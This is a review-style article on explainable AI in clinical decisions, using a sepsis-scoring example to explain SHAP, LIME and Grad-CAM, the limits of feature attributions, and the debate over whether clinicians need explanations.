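# Safety, robustness and value alignment in explainable AI for clinical decisions

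## What explainable clinical AI is and what explanations are expected to do

Explainable AI is artificial intelligence whose output comes with information meant to show a person why the system produced it. In medicine the output is usually a diagnosis, a risk estimate or a suggested treatment, and the explanation may be a coloured overlay on a scan, a ranked list of laboratory values or a paragraph of text. The idea is older than the term, and Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, trace it to MYCIN, a medical system of the 1970s with a large explanation component. The need has grown with machine learning, which fits a mathematical function to past cases. A model is called a black box when this function has so many parameters, combined in such complicated ways, that nobody can follow it at an ordinary human level.

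Martens and colleagues list five purposes of explanation: gaining acceptance for a system, justifying single decisions, revealing faulty reasoning during use, improving models, and learning over the longer term. Safety depends mostly on revealing faulty reasoning. *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a 2026 study with cardiovascular professionals, states that clinicians must be able to understand and verify the logic behind a model's predictions.

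### From blood test to decision

Suppose a 56-year-old arrives in an emergency department with a high fever and low blood pressure. The doctor suspects sepsis, a dysregulated response to infection in which early treatment matters a great deal. She orders a blood culture and a Sepsis ImmunoScore, software from the company Prenosis that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised in April 2024. The patient's figures in this example come from the sample screen in the FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore* (2024) reproduces.

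The software takes up to 22 inputs from the electronic record, covering age, vital signs and blood tests. Twelve are required. The other ten, including lactate and albumin, may be missing, in which case the software estimates them from its training data, as it does for this patient's albumin. The values go into a random forest, a model that here averages the results of 1,000 simple decision trees. A person could work through any one tree on paper, but could hardly work out the average of all 1,000.

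The model gives a score of 92 on a scale from 0 to 100, which falls in the highest of four risk bands. The decision summary warns against reading the score as a probability, and in the validation study 23 of the 33 patients in that band had sepsis. A model's training objective is the quantity that developers train it to optimise, including the label it predicts or the reward it receives. Here the label was sepsis, as defined by the Sepsis-3 consensus. Software and a team of three physicians assigned this label using the records of past patients, 2,366 of whom made up the training data.

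The doctor sees two lists alongside the score. The list of inputs that increased the predicted risk includes a respiratory rate of 63, a systolic blood pressure of 77, a high procalcitonin (a blood marker of bacterial infection) and a temperature of 39.9 °C. The list of inputs that decreased it includes platelets, creatinine, age and white cell count. This kind of explanation is a feature attribution, which gives each input a number for how much it contributed to one prediction. It is also post hoc, meaning that a method separate from the model's own calculation produces it after the prediction. The method here, SHAP, takes the difference between this patient's score and the average score and divides it among the inputs.

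The FDA's letter says that nobody should use the score as the sole basis for a decision, so the doctor weighs it against what she finds at the bedside and either starts antibiotics or waits. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) studied COMPOSER, a model whose alerts go first to a nurse, at two emergency departments in San Diego. Nurses answered more than half of the alerts by choosing to notify a physician immediately, and antibiotics were given sooner in those cases. In-hospital mortality among septic patients was 9.5%, compared with the 11.4% statistically projected from earlier months. The study had no randomised control group, and only one of the two sites showed a significant fall in mortality on its own. Even so, it suggests that the benefit of a prediction depends on what nurses and doctors do with it.

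### Convincing, accurate and stable

The doctor's two lists are plausible because they read almost like a textbook account of sepsis. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what drove the model's output, and a reader cannot judge it from the lists alone. For example, the white cell count of 11.5 is slightly above the upper limit of normal in many laboratories, yet it appears among the values that lowered the risk. A doctor may find this implausible and take it for a mistake. It could equally be a faithful account of a model that learned from very sick people, for whom 11.5 is unremarkable, and according to the decision summary, the relation between inputs and output may be complex.

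Robustness is how well predictions or explanations hold up when the input or setting changes in ways that should not matter. If a nurse retakes a patient's temperature and gets 39.8 instead of 39.9, neither the score nor the lists should change much. Moving a model to another hospital is a harder test because it usually brings distribution shift, a difference between the patients, equipment or practice the model was trained on and those where it is used. ImmunoScore's developers trained it at hospitals in Illinois and Missouri and validated it on 746 patients in Boston, Chicago and Royal Oak, Michigan, but the Chicago and Royal Oak hospitals had also supplied patients for tuning the model.

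A model may also fail at other hospitals because it relies on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no stable medical link to the disease. For example, a sepsis model might be trained at a hospital where doctors order a lactate test only when they are already worried. Simply having a lactate result would predict sepsis there, but not at a hospital that measures lactate in everyone.

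### Kinds of explanation

An attribution list is one of several forms of explanation. An interpretable model needs no separate explanation because it is simple or structured enough for a person to follow its actual calculation. Examples include a short decision tree and a score that adds two points for low blood pressure and one for fever. For images, developers show feature attributions as colours over the picture, called a heat map or saliency map. On a chest X-ray, the map might highlight the lower left lung.

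A system can explain its output by showing a similar past case. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) gives the example of a program that diagnoses diabetic eye disease from a photograph of the retina and could show the most similar stored image alongside its result. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the output, as in "the risk would be low if lactate were normal". A language model can also produce a rationale, which is text that gives reasons for its answer, including any step-by-step reasoning it displays.

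All of these explanations describe a model, but readers easily take them for descriptions of the disease. If a model's risk score rises with lactate, a drug that lowers the patient's lactate would lower the score but not necessarily the danger to the patient. Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, make the same point about attributions, which show what contributed to an output but do not by themselves identify a causal mechanism or a treatment that works.

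### The argument that explanation makes AI safe

The case for explanation as a safety measure is seldom set out in full. It needs four steps:

1. The explanation is faithful to what drove the output.
2. It lets a clinician see that the model is wrong, when it is.
3. The clinician then acts on this and overrides the model.
4. The model's goal is the right one to begin with.

Any one of them can fail while the other three hold. If the lists on the doctor's screen misdescribed the random forest, she would be checking reasons that had little to do with the score. Something similar happens with language models' rationales. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), a study of these models in clinical decision support, found that only 19.2% of the symptoms in their explanations had driven the answer.

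Suppose that the lists are perfectly faithful, and that the patient has acute pancreatitis and no infection. Pancreatitis can also cause fever, low blood pressure and high inflammatory markers. The model's prediction of sepsis is therefore wrong, even though the model relied on exactly the values listed and a doctor would expect those values in sepsis. Hatherley and colleagues describe this as a gap between explanation, which is an account of how a reasoner arrived at a judgement, and justification, which is an account of why the judgement is a good one.

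A doctor may also see the error plainly and still treat for sepsis, because a score of 92 is hard to ignore in a full department. This is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong. The FDA's letter lists overreliance among the risks of sepsis software. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes dermatology experiments in which explanations were associated with greater automation bias in lay participants, while experienced physicians were more resistant to incorrect advice.

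Finally, a system's goal can be wrong even when everything else is in order. Value alignment is agreement between what a system optimises or recommends and what patients, clinicians and the health system have reason to want. ImmunoScore's developers set the border between "low" and "medium" risk so that half of the patients without sepsis would fall above it, matching the share of non-septic patients who already receive antibiotics within three hours of a blood culture. In the validation study, 7 of the 232 patients in the low band had sepsis. A hospital struggling with antibiotic resistance might want the border higher, while the families of those seven patients might want it lower. Neither would be misunderstanding the model, and a list of influential laboratory values would not show them that the border depends on this choice.

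A tool can be safe even if the argument fails for it. Critics of explanation start from the point that a black box that is right often enough may do far more good than harm.

### The dispute over explanation

*The Allure of Simplicity* (2023) distinguishes three responses to black boxes in medicine: explain them, rely on their performance in testing (reliabilism), or replace them with models people can understand. Most of the dispute is about which response is worth pursuing.

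In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to earn health workers' trust, make the decision process transparent or reduce bias when the decision is about an individual patient. They recommend rigorous internal and external validation instead, which means testing the model on new patients from the institution where it was developed and from others. They also advise against making explainability a requirement for clinical use.

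Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, offer a reason for the disappointment. According to them, a post hoc method usually fits a second, simpler model to the black box's predictions. The simpler model cannot match the black box perfectly, or the two would be no different, and the black box still makes the decisions. The user gets "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the system works. Tiny changes in the input may also produce quite different explanations, and an investigator who relies on the simpler model after an accident may look for the cause in the wrong place.

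Babic and colleagues propose following drug regulation and running more clinical trials, at least for riskier devices, of how a tool performs in the hands of its intended users. Many physicians know little about the trials behind a drug they prescribe, but they reasonably trust it because the regulator and other experts have examined it. Babic and colleagues make an exception for rationing. If a model decides who gets one of a limited number of dialysis machines, fairness may require a rule that people can inspect in advance, and an interpretable model is then worth some loss of accuracy.

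The philosopher Alex John London called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice", pointing out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing its mechanism. Hatherley and colleagues reply that preferring accurate but opaque models may itself be a lethal prejudice, because patients' health depends on the people who use the software as well as on its accuracy. Experts often reject an algorithm they find opaque, even after watching it perform well, so a less accurate system that they can understand may leave patients better off. Hatherley and colleagues add that the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputes that simpler models are less accurate, particularly for structured data with meaningful features.

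This is a claim about what could happen, and Hatherley and colleagues cite no trial in which a readable system led to better patient outcomes than a more accurate opaque one. They also relied on the lack of evidence that even very accurate systems helped patients, but later results from COMPOSER, a deep-learning model, have weakened that support. Their defence does not cover post hoc explanation, which they consider too incomplete and uncertain to resolve the problem.

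In *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, Blackman and Veerapen (2025) reviewed 34 publications and found neither a consensus nor a trend over time on whether explainability is necessary. They record a debate about distribution shift, in which one side argues that drug trials carry over to ordinary practice fairly well, whereas a model can fail in another hospital in the same city. For example, a system that had outperformed expert ophthalmologists during training could not grade many photographs at a Thai hospital because they were too badly lit. Blackman and Veerapen reply that a clinician can compare a patient with a black box's training population, much as with the participants in a drug trial, and that a wrong result can still come with a rational-looking explanation. Their point about explanations seems right, but the comparison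 is possible only where developers publish enough about their data.

In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) restate the case for explainability but accept much of the criticism, including that explanations can mislead, that users misread them, and that proper evaluation is still necessary. They argue that a hospital can have a model that is both tested and explained, and that an explanation that makes no clinical sense can expose a bad model before anyone pays for a trial. They compare the misuse of explanations to the misuse of *p*-values, which is not a good reason to abandon significance testing. But this comparison also lends considerable support to the critics, since many researchers misread *p*-values despite their training in statistics.

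Their better point is that explanations are easier to interpret for some types of data than for others. A bright patch on a heat map does not show what the model detected there, whereas "glucose" or "systolic pressure" has a plain meaning that a clinician can weigh. The doctor with the sepsis screen can therefore judge whether the explanation makes medical sense more easily than a radiologist with a heat map can, but she still cannot tell whether it reflects how the model produced its output.

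By 2026 the debate had shifted somewhat from whether to demand explanations to what each kind is good for. Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, argue that a feature attribution may be enough to communicate a risk, but that justifying an intervention requires a counterfactual or mechanistic explanation. *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* (2026) argues that interpretability supports trustworthy AI but cannot make up for unreliable evidence or limited validation. Stan and colleagues call for studies that compare people's performance with and without explanations while keeping the AI's predictions the same. Such evidence is scarce. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a 2026 systematic review, found that none of the studies using explanation methods had comprehensively validated the explanations with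 clinicians.

### Auditing a model and deciding about a patient

Specifying who will use the explanation resolves part of the disagreement. In a 2020 talk reported in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi warned that explanations could lead doctors to over-trust a tool, but she also recommended them for auditing and monitoring models. Babic and colleagues likewise accept that researchers may use rough approximations of a black box to generate hypotheses and then test them.

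A wrong explanation has very different consequences for an auditor and a doctor. An auditor can review the attributions for thousands of past patients. If the presence of a lactate result often ranks near the top, she can remove that feature, retrain the model and compare error rates at another hospital. If the attributions misled her, she has lost a few days. The doctor with the 56-year-old has one list, a few minutes and no way to tell whether the list is faithful to the model. A pattern across many patients can also be reliable even when random errors would make any single explanation useless, but not if the method errs in the same direction every time.

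Cinà and colleagues object to too sharp a separation, because clinicians who notice odd reasons in individual cases can report them, and the reports may expose a fault in the whole model. This is a fair description of how a hospital might catch a shortcut, but it treats the clinician as one more auditor and doesn't help with the immediate decision about the patient.

In the same talk, Ghassemi argued that doctors making that decision need to know when the model is likely to be wrong, perhaps because it was trained on a different population. COMPOSER addresses this without explaining the score. It compares each record with the training samples and marks the case "indeterminate" when they are too different. Boussina and colleagues cite a 75% reduction in false alarms as a result.

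## Feature scores and heat maps as an account of the model

The method behind the two lists on the sepsis screen determines whether they reflect how the software reached its score. Three methods are common in medical AI: SHAP, which produced those lists; LIME, which also scores each input; and Grad-CAM, which draws a heat map. Each computes something well defined, but readers often mistake it for something else.

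### How SHAP divides a prediction

SHAP borrows its arithmetic from game theory, where the Shapley value is a rule for sharing a team's winnings among players who contributed in different combinations. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treated a model's inputs as the players and its prediction as the winnings. The score for input *i* is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

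Here *F* is the set of all inputs, *S* is any group of inputs that excludes *i*, and *v(S)* is the model's expected output given only the inputs in *S*. The term in square brackets is the change in expected output from adding *i* to *S*. The fraction weights the groups so that the result is the average change over every possible order of adding the inputs one at a time.

Suppose a model predicts the risk of sepsis from only two signs, high lactate and low blood pressure. It puts the risk at 0.10 for a patient with neither sign, 0.30 with high lactate alone, 0.20 with low blood pressure alone and 0.60 with both. For a patient with both, adding high lactate first raises the predicted risk by 0.20 (from 0.10 to 0.30), and adding it second raises it by 0.40 (from 0.20 to 0.60), so its score is the average, 0.30. Low blood pressure adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.30 if it comes second, so its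 score is 0.20. The two scores add up to 0.50, the difference between this patient's predicted risk and the 0.10 for a patient with neither sign.

If the same patient's lactate were normal, the model's risk estimate would fall from 0.60 to 0.20, a drop of 0.40, but lactate's SHAP score is only 0.30. Normal blood pressure would lower the risk by 0.30, but its SHAP score is only 0.20. The scores are smaller because 0.20 of the risk appears only when both signs are present. SHAP splits this shared part evenly between them, but correcting either sign removes all of it. A SHAP score is therefore a feature's share of the total, not the effect of changing that feature. No list of scores could give both here, because the two effects add up to 0.70, which is more than the patient's whole risk.

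Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores of this kind with three properties: the scores and the starting value add up to the prediction, a missing input scores zero, and an input's score never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much in every combination. These properties are reasonable for dividing credit among inputs, but they don't guarantee that a doctor can tell from the scores what would happen if the lactate came down.

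### The choice of baseline

Most models cannot run with blanks, so *v(S)* needs a rule for filling in the inputs that are not in the group. The example above filled them in with normal values. SHAP software usually takes them from a sample of past patients and averages the results. This reference point is the baseline, and the scores depend heavily on it, as the same patient and the same model show:

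| Baseline | Starting risk | Lactate | Low pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patient with neither sign | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| An equal mix of all four kinds of patient | 0.30 | 0.175 | 0.125 |
| A patient with high lactate and normal pressure | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |

All three rows are correct. With the last baseline, lactate scores zero because the patient's lactate is the same as the reference patient's, although a normal lactate would still cut the risk by 0.40. Similarly, the odd white cell count on the sepsis screen may lower the risk only relative to other patients with suspected sepsis, and would raise it relative to a healthy person. A screen that shows the list without naming the comparison is therefore incomplete.

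Correlated inputs cause another problem for feature scores. Lundberg and Lee defined *v(S)* to account for the correlations, but offered independence as a simplifying assumption. Under that assumption, the software may combine one patient's very low blood pressure with another's normal heart rate and lactate, and then run the model on values unlike those of any patient in its training data. If the calculation does account for the correlations, an input that the model ignores can receive a large score merely because it is correlated with one that the model uses.

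A score of zero can also mislead. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives constructed examples in which the only relevant input scores zero. A clinical version could involve beta blockers, which slow the heart and so make a normal pulse less reassuring. Suppose a model predicts a risk of 0.30 for every patient on a beta blocker. For everyone else, it predicts 0.60 with a fast pulse and 0.20 with a normal one. The baseline contains all four kinds of patient equally. For a patient on the drug with a normal pulse, SHAP gives the drug 0 and the pulse −0.05. Yet changing this patient's pulse would not change the prediction, while without the drug the predicted risk would have been 0.20. The drug scores zero because SHAP averages two effects that cancel: the drug lowers the predicted risk by 0.05 when it is added before the pulse and raises it by 0.05 when it is added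 after.

The SHAP score of zero is the correct average, but a clinician will read it as "this did not matter". *The Explanation Game* (2025) traces such misleading scores to the usual rule for *v(S)*, not to Shapley's averaging, and proposes a logic-based alternative.

### How LIME and Grad-CAM work

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which explains a prediction by imitating the model in the neighbourhood of one case. It divides the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of similar pixels. It then makes thousands of altered copies with random parts missing, runs the model on each copy, and fits a simple linear formula to the outputs. Copies closer to the original count for more. The formula should keep this loss small:

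$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)=\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl[f(z)-g(z')\bigr]^2,\qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

In LIME, *f* is the model, *g* is the linear formula, *z* is an altered copy of the original input *x*, and *z′* records which parts of *x* the copy kept. *D* is the distance between *z* and *x*, and σ sets how quickly a copy's weight falls with that distance. LIME penalizes formulas with many terms, and the coefficients of the formula it selects are the feature scores.

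The two-sign example has only four possible copies. If all four count equally, LIME gives lactate 0.30 and low pressure 0.20, the same as SHAP. If σ is so small that the copy with neither sign hardly counts, the scores approach 0.40 and 0.30, the effects of correcting each sign alone. The meaning of the list therefore depends on a setting that the reader never sees. With equal weights, the formula gives this patient a risk of 0.55, while the model gives 0.60, because no straight-line formula can reproduce a combination effect. Ribeiro and colleagues pointed out that software can measure this misfit and show it to the user, which seems a sensible minimum.

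LIME is also limited because it explains an image model's prediction only in terms of patches of the image. Ribeiro and colleagues gave the example of a model that calls sepia-toned photographs "retro", which can't be explained by pointing to particular patches because the tone is everywhere. An X-ray model that relied on overall exposure would raise the same problem.

Grad-CAM works inside an image network. The last convolutional layer of such a network holds a stack of small grids, and each grid records where in the image the network detected some learned pattern. *Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced a way of weighting these grids for one diagnosis *c*:

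$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad \text{map}=\mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Bigr)$$

The derivative measures how much the score for the diagnosis, *yᶜ*, would rise if pattern *k* were slightly stronger at position *(i, j)*. Averaging it over all *Z* positions gives the pattern one weight. The method then adds up the weighted grids, sets negative totals to zero (the ReLU step) and stretches the result over the image. Suppose one pattern is dense white areas, with a weight of 0.5, and another is rib edges, with a weight of −0.2. A position where their strengths are 4 and 1 totals 1.8 and is highlighted, while one where they are 0 and 3 totals −0.6, which is set to zero and left blank.

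Each step discards information. The grid may have only seven cells along each side, so the smooth colours make the map look more precise than it is. Setting negative totals to zero hides regions that counted against the diagnosis. Averaging can also cancel out a pattern that raises the score in one place and lowers it in another, even though the model used it in both.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

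*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that, for a large class of methods, the scores don't contain the information needed to answer practical questions about the model near one patient, such as whether the predicted risk would go up or down if an input rose a little. Even a careful reader therefore can't learn to recover that information from the scores through experience.

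The class covers every method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline average. It is linear if, when a model adds up a separate effect for each input, each input's score depends only on that input's effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients adds up a neural network's sensitivity to an input along a path from the baseline to the patient's values.

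A feature's score does not show whether increasing that feature would raise or lower the predicted risk, even in a model with one input. If lactate is the only input, completeness requires its score to equal the patient's predicted risk minus the average predicted risk. If the patient's risk is 0.60 and the average is 0.20, lactate scores 0.40. It would get this score both in a model where risk is still rising at the patient's lactate level and in one where risk has peaked and is falling.

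Bilodeau and colleagues extended this to models with many inputs. They treated the scores as a diagnostic test result and the model's behaviour as the condition being tested for, and showed that specificity cannot exceed one minus sensitivity, so the test is no better than random guessing. This limit applies to guarantees that must hold for every model in a class, and the class must be rich enough to include simple piecewise linear functions, as ordinary neural networks are. A random forest like the one behind the Sepsis ImmunoScore does not meet that condition exactly because its output changes in steps, but the one-input example also applies to it.

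Worst cases can be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. They proved that, for a very simple family of random curves, the sign of the score gives the wrong direction between a quarter and a half of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of small images, and found the true answers by varying one input at a time. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing on almost all the datasets. LIME and plain gradients did much better than guessing on some of the tables, but no method did on the images. None of the data came from patients, and the image tests examined single pixels, which is not how a radiologist reads a heat map. The results for tables are therefore more relevant to a list of laboratory values.

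Medical researchers have already made this mistake. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials that concluded from Shapley values near zero that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the survival comparison. The beta blocker example shows why that conclusion does not follow.

The theorem still allows some conclusions about a model's behaviour. If the model is linear, the scores reveal its behaviour, and gradients are reliable for sufficiently small changes. Most usefully, anyone who can run the model can change an input and see how the output changes. Entering a normal lactate for the patient with both signs gives a risk of 0.20, which reveals the effect of 0.40 that SHAP did not show. Bilodeau and colleagues calculated that about 20,000 runs would be enough to test whether a model reacts to a watermark of ten pixels, with no false alarms and over 90% sensitivity, provided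 that the model's output cannot change too abruptly. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together, and altered inputs can again describe impossible patients. Even so, for a handful of laboratory values, there seems to be little reason for a screen to show shares of credit instead of answers to "what if" questions.

Another option is to score inputs in groups. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and gives a positive result for group scores. In the sepsis example, a grouped explanation could show that lactate and pressure together add 0.50, without dividing that amount between them.

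### Randomising the model

Heat maps need a different kind of check, because few people need an explanation of a single pixel. If a map looks the same for a network that has learned nothing, it cannot be describing what the trained network learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) bases two tests on this idea.

In one test, they replaced the learned weights of trained networks, including one that recognises objects in everyday photographs, with random numbers. They started at the layer nearest the output and worked down, comparing the new heat map with the original at each stage. In the other test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network has learned no real link between images and labels and does no better than chance on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a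 properly trained network.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when the model's weights were randomized, as they should. Guided Backpropagation, which keeps only the positive signals as it traces a prediction back to the pixels, hardly changed even when every weight was random. Its combination with Grad-CAM hardly changed either. Integrated Gradients fell in between. Its map still showed the outline of a bird after many layers were randomized, so a person looking at it would have noticed little change, even though the signed scores had almost no correlation with the original ones.

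Adebayo and colleagues compared the failing methods to an edge detector, a classical program that traces sharp transitions in an image without using any model. In medical images, the border of a tumour or a collapsed lung is often an edge, so a method that only traced edges would frequently mark the right place.

Later work qualified these results. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) tested methods that leave the gradients unmodified, including a version of SHAP for neural networks, and found that they all respond to randomised weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome also depends on the images. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation passed. A failure on one set of images may therefore not show that a method is unreliable on others.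 Passing is also weak evidence in a method's favour, since a map of random noise that changed with the weights would pass too.

### Heat maps and marked lesions

The most natural way for a doctor to test a heat map is to have an expert outline the lesion and see whether the map falls on it. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, describes a mammography study that checked whether the map's brightest point lay inside the marked lesion. The point was inside in 41% of cases for Grad-CAM, 35% for the variant Eigen-CAM and 30% for Grad-CAM++, a refinement meant to handle several lesions in one image.

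Grad-CAM++ did better on microscope images. In *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology*, Costa da Silva (2026) compared five heat-map methods on three networks that detect breast cancer in lymph nodes. He scored the maps against pathologists' outlines on 2,847 small tissue patches, counting only those the network had classified correctly. The measure was intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the map and the outline divided by the total area they cover.

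He also ran a test of faithfulness that does not require a pathologist. The test replaces the pixels that a map ranks highest with the image's average colour, in 100 steps, and records how far the predicted probability of cancer falls on average. The fall should be large if the map highlights the pixels the model relied on.

| Method | Overlap with pathologists (IoU, best network) | Average fall in probability (three networks) | Seconds per image |
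|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| LIME, average of three versions | 0.49 | 0.53 | 31.7 |
| SHAP | 0.46 | 0.61 | 14.2 |
| LIME with a square grid | 0.44 | 0.49 | 8.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.04 |

Grad-CAM++ agreed best with the pathologists, but SHAP was the most faithful by the masking test. Costa da Silva recommends Grad-CAM++ for routine work and SHAP where faithfulness matters most, but says a study with pathologists must come before any deployment.

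An IoU of 0.52 is hard to interpret without a comparison. A map that coloured an entire patch would score 0.50 on any patch that was half tumour. Costa da Silva rightly adds that the pathologists do not agree perfectly with each other, which limits how high the score can be.

Overlap between a heat map and a lesion also depends on both what the model used and how accurately the method describes it. A map may miss the lesion because the method misdescribed a model that used the lesion, or because it correctly described a model that used other parts of the image. A map that covers the lesion may be faithful, or it may have picked up an edge that any picture of the lesion contains. Agreement with an expert is by definition a measure of plausibility, and it is evidence of faithfulness only if there is independent reason to think that the model uses the lesion.

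Costa da Silva argues that if the networks relied on spurious cues, the more accurate ones would not have maps that agreed better with the pathologists. They did agree better, with a rank correlation of 0.81 across 15 combinations of method and network. But the 15 combinations involve only three networks, and so only three levels of accuracy, which makes this much weaker evidence than the same correlation across 15 different networks would be.

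The masking test comes closer to measuring faithfulness, but the output may fall simply because an image with grey holes is unlike anything in the network's training data. The test also favours methods that are themselves defined by replacing inputs with a baseline. This probably explains how SHAP can rank first here and do no better than guessing in Bilodeau and colleagues' work. A method can accurately show the effect of replacing large parts of an image and still be useless for showing the effect of a small change to one input.

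Tests of either kind have been rare. The radiology review cites a survey of 490 deep-learning studies in radiology published between 2016 and early 2021. Of the 179 that used explanation methods, only one formally measured the quality of its explanations.

### Small changes, repeated runs and retrained models

Even a faithful explanation is of limited use if it changes whenever a nurse repeats a measurement. One way to express this is the largest change in the explanation relative to the change in the input, over all inputs within a small distance ε:

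$$S(x)=\max_{0<\lVert x'-x\rVert\le\varepsilon}\frac{\lVert E(x')-E(x)\rVert}{\lVert x'-x\rVert}$$

*E(x)* is the list of scores for patient *x*, and a high *S* means an unstable explanation. Suppose the two-sign model counts lactate as high above 2.0 mmol/L, and the lactate of a patient with low blood pressure falls from 2.1 to 1.9. The SHAP scores, measured from the patient with neither sign, fall from 0.30 to 0 for lactate and from 0.20 to 0.10 for blood pressure. The ratio is about 1.6 per mmol/L, which suggests instability, but a faithful explanation had to change because the model's predicted risk fell from 0.60 to 0.20. A method that returned the same list for every patient would have a perfect *S* of zero. The measure therefore makes most sense for changes that barely affect the prediction.

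Some instability comes purely from the method. A LIME explanation is based on a random sample of altered copies of the patient's data. With the sepsis software's 22 inputs, each either kept or removed, there are about 4.2 million possible copies, and a sample of 5,000 covers roughly 0.1% of them. Two runs on the same patient draw different samples and can rank inputs with similar scores in a different order. Ribeiro and colleagues called the method "fairly robust to sampling noise" in 2016, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) demonstrated sources of uncertainty in LIME that users should not overlook. Halving the noise takes about four times as many copies. Fixing the random seed makes LIME repeat the same explanation but does not improve it.

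Explanations of tissue images have similar problems. Graziani, Palatnik de Sousa and colleagues found that LIME's default settings did not give stable, understandable explanations of these images, and improved the method by using outlines of cell nuclei as the parts to remove. In Costa da Silva's comparison, SHAP gave noticeably different maps for patches of similar structure. He attributes this to SHAP's sensitivity to its baseline, which was 200 random patches without tumour. He also warns that differences in staining between laboratories could shift the maps even when the tissue is the same. Researchers have also shown that people can deliberately manipulate heat maps, so an explanation from an untrusted source deserves extra caution.

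Retraining a model can change its explanations without changing its accuracy. C-reactive protein and procalcitonin both tend to rise in bacterial infection. If they always rose together in the training data, one model might rely entirely on C-reactive protein and another entirely on procalcitonin, and their predictions would be identical. SHAP would describe each model correctly but rank the two markers in opposite orders. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are collinear, meaning that they carry nearly the same information, no ranking can order every pair of features, be faithful to each model, and stay the same across models that are almost equally accurate. The feature that SHAP ranked highest changed between models in 68% of 77 public datasets.

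A reader who wants to learn which marker matters in sepsis should not trust the ranking from any single model, and would do better to treat the two markers as tied. But the difference between the rankings may be useful to a reader who wants to know how a particular model works. For example, some arthritis drugs suppress C-reactive protein, so in patients who take them, the model that relies on this marker could miss infections that the other model catches.

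### When methods disagree

Since each method measures something different, two methods can produce different explanations for the same prediction. Researchers call this the disagreement problem. In the pathology comparison, Costa da Silva measured the overlap between the maps using the Dice coefficient, which runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. The maps from Grad-CAM++ and averaged LIME overlapped most, at 0.71, and those from Grad-CAM and square-grid LIME overlapped least, at 0.52.

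He takes the agreement among Grad-CAM++, averaged LIME and SHAP as a sign that they have found regions the model uses, and suggests showing pathologists the areas that at least two of the three mark. This would filter out artifacts specific to one method, such as the random noise in LIME. It would not remove errors that the methods share, and they can agree just because they all respond to the same conspicuous structures in the tissue.

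The radiology review treats small differences between heat maps as normal and large ones as a warning, such as when one map marks a mass in the lung and another marks the edge of the image. It advises against choosing the map that fits one's clinical intuition, because doing so confirms what the doctor already thought instead of checking the model. It recommends that radiologists instead look at validation data, raise the discrepancy with the vendor or the hospital's informatics team, and judge the case independently. This is good advice for the hospital, but only the last step helps much with the current patient.

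Clinicians may not see disagreement between explanation methods as a problem. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units in 2024. They showed the clinicians a prototype that warns of a patient's deterioration up to eight hours ahead, with three main factors from each of two explanation methods. For one patient, the top factor from one method matched the vital sign that later triggered the hospital's alarm, while none of the other method's factors did. For a second patient, both methods included the right vital sign but ranked it differently.

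The participants were largely untroubled, as long as the alert was accurate. Most said that they would examine the patient after an alert in any case, and three pointed out that different explanations can lead to the same decision. One senior doctor compared this to different pieces of evidence that support the same conclusion. Six said that they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. This is reasonable if a nurse uses the alert only to decide whom to check on next, because its accuracy then matters more than the reasons behind it.

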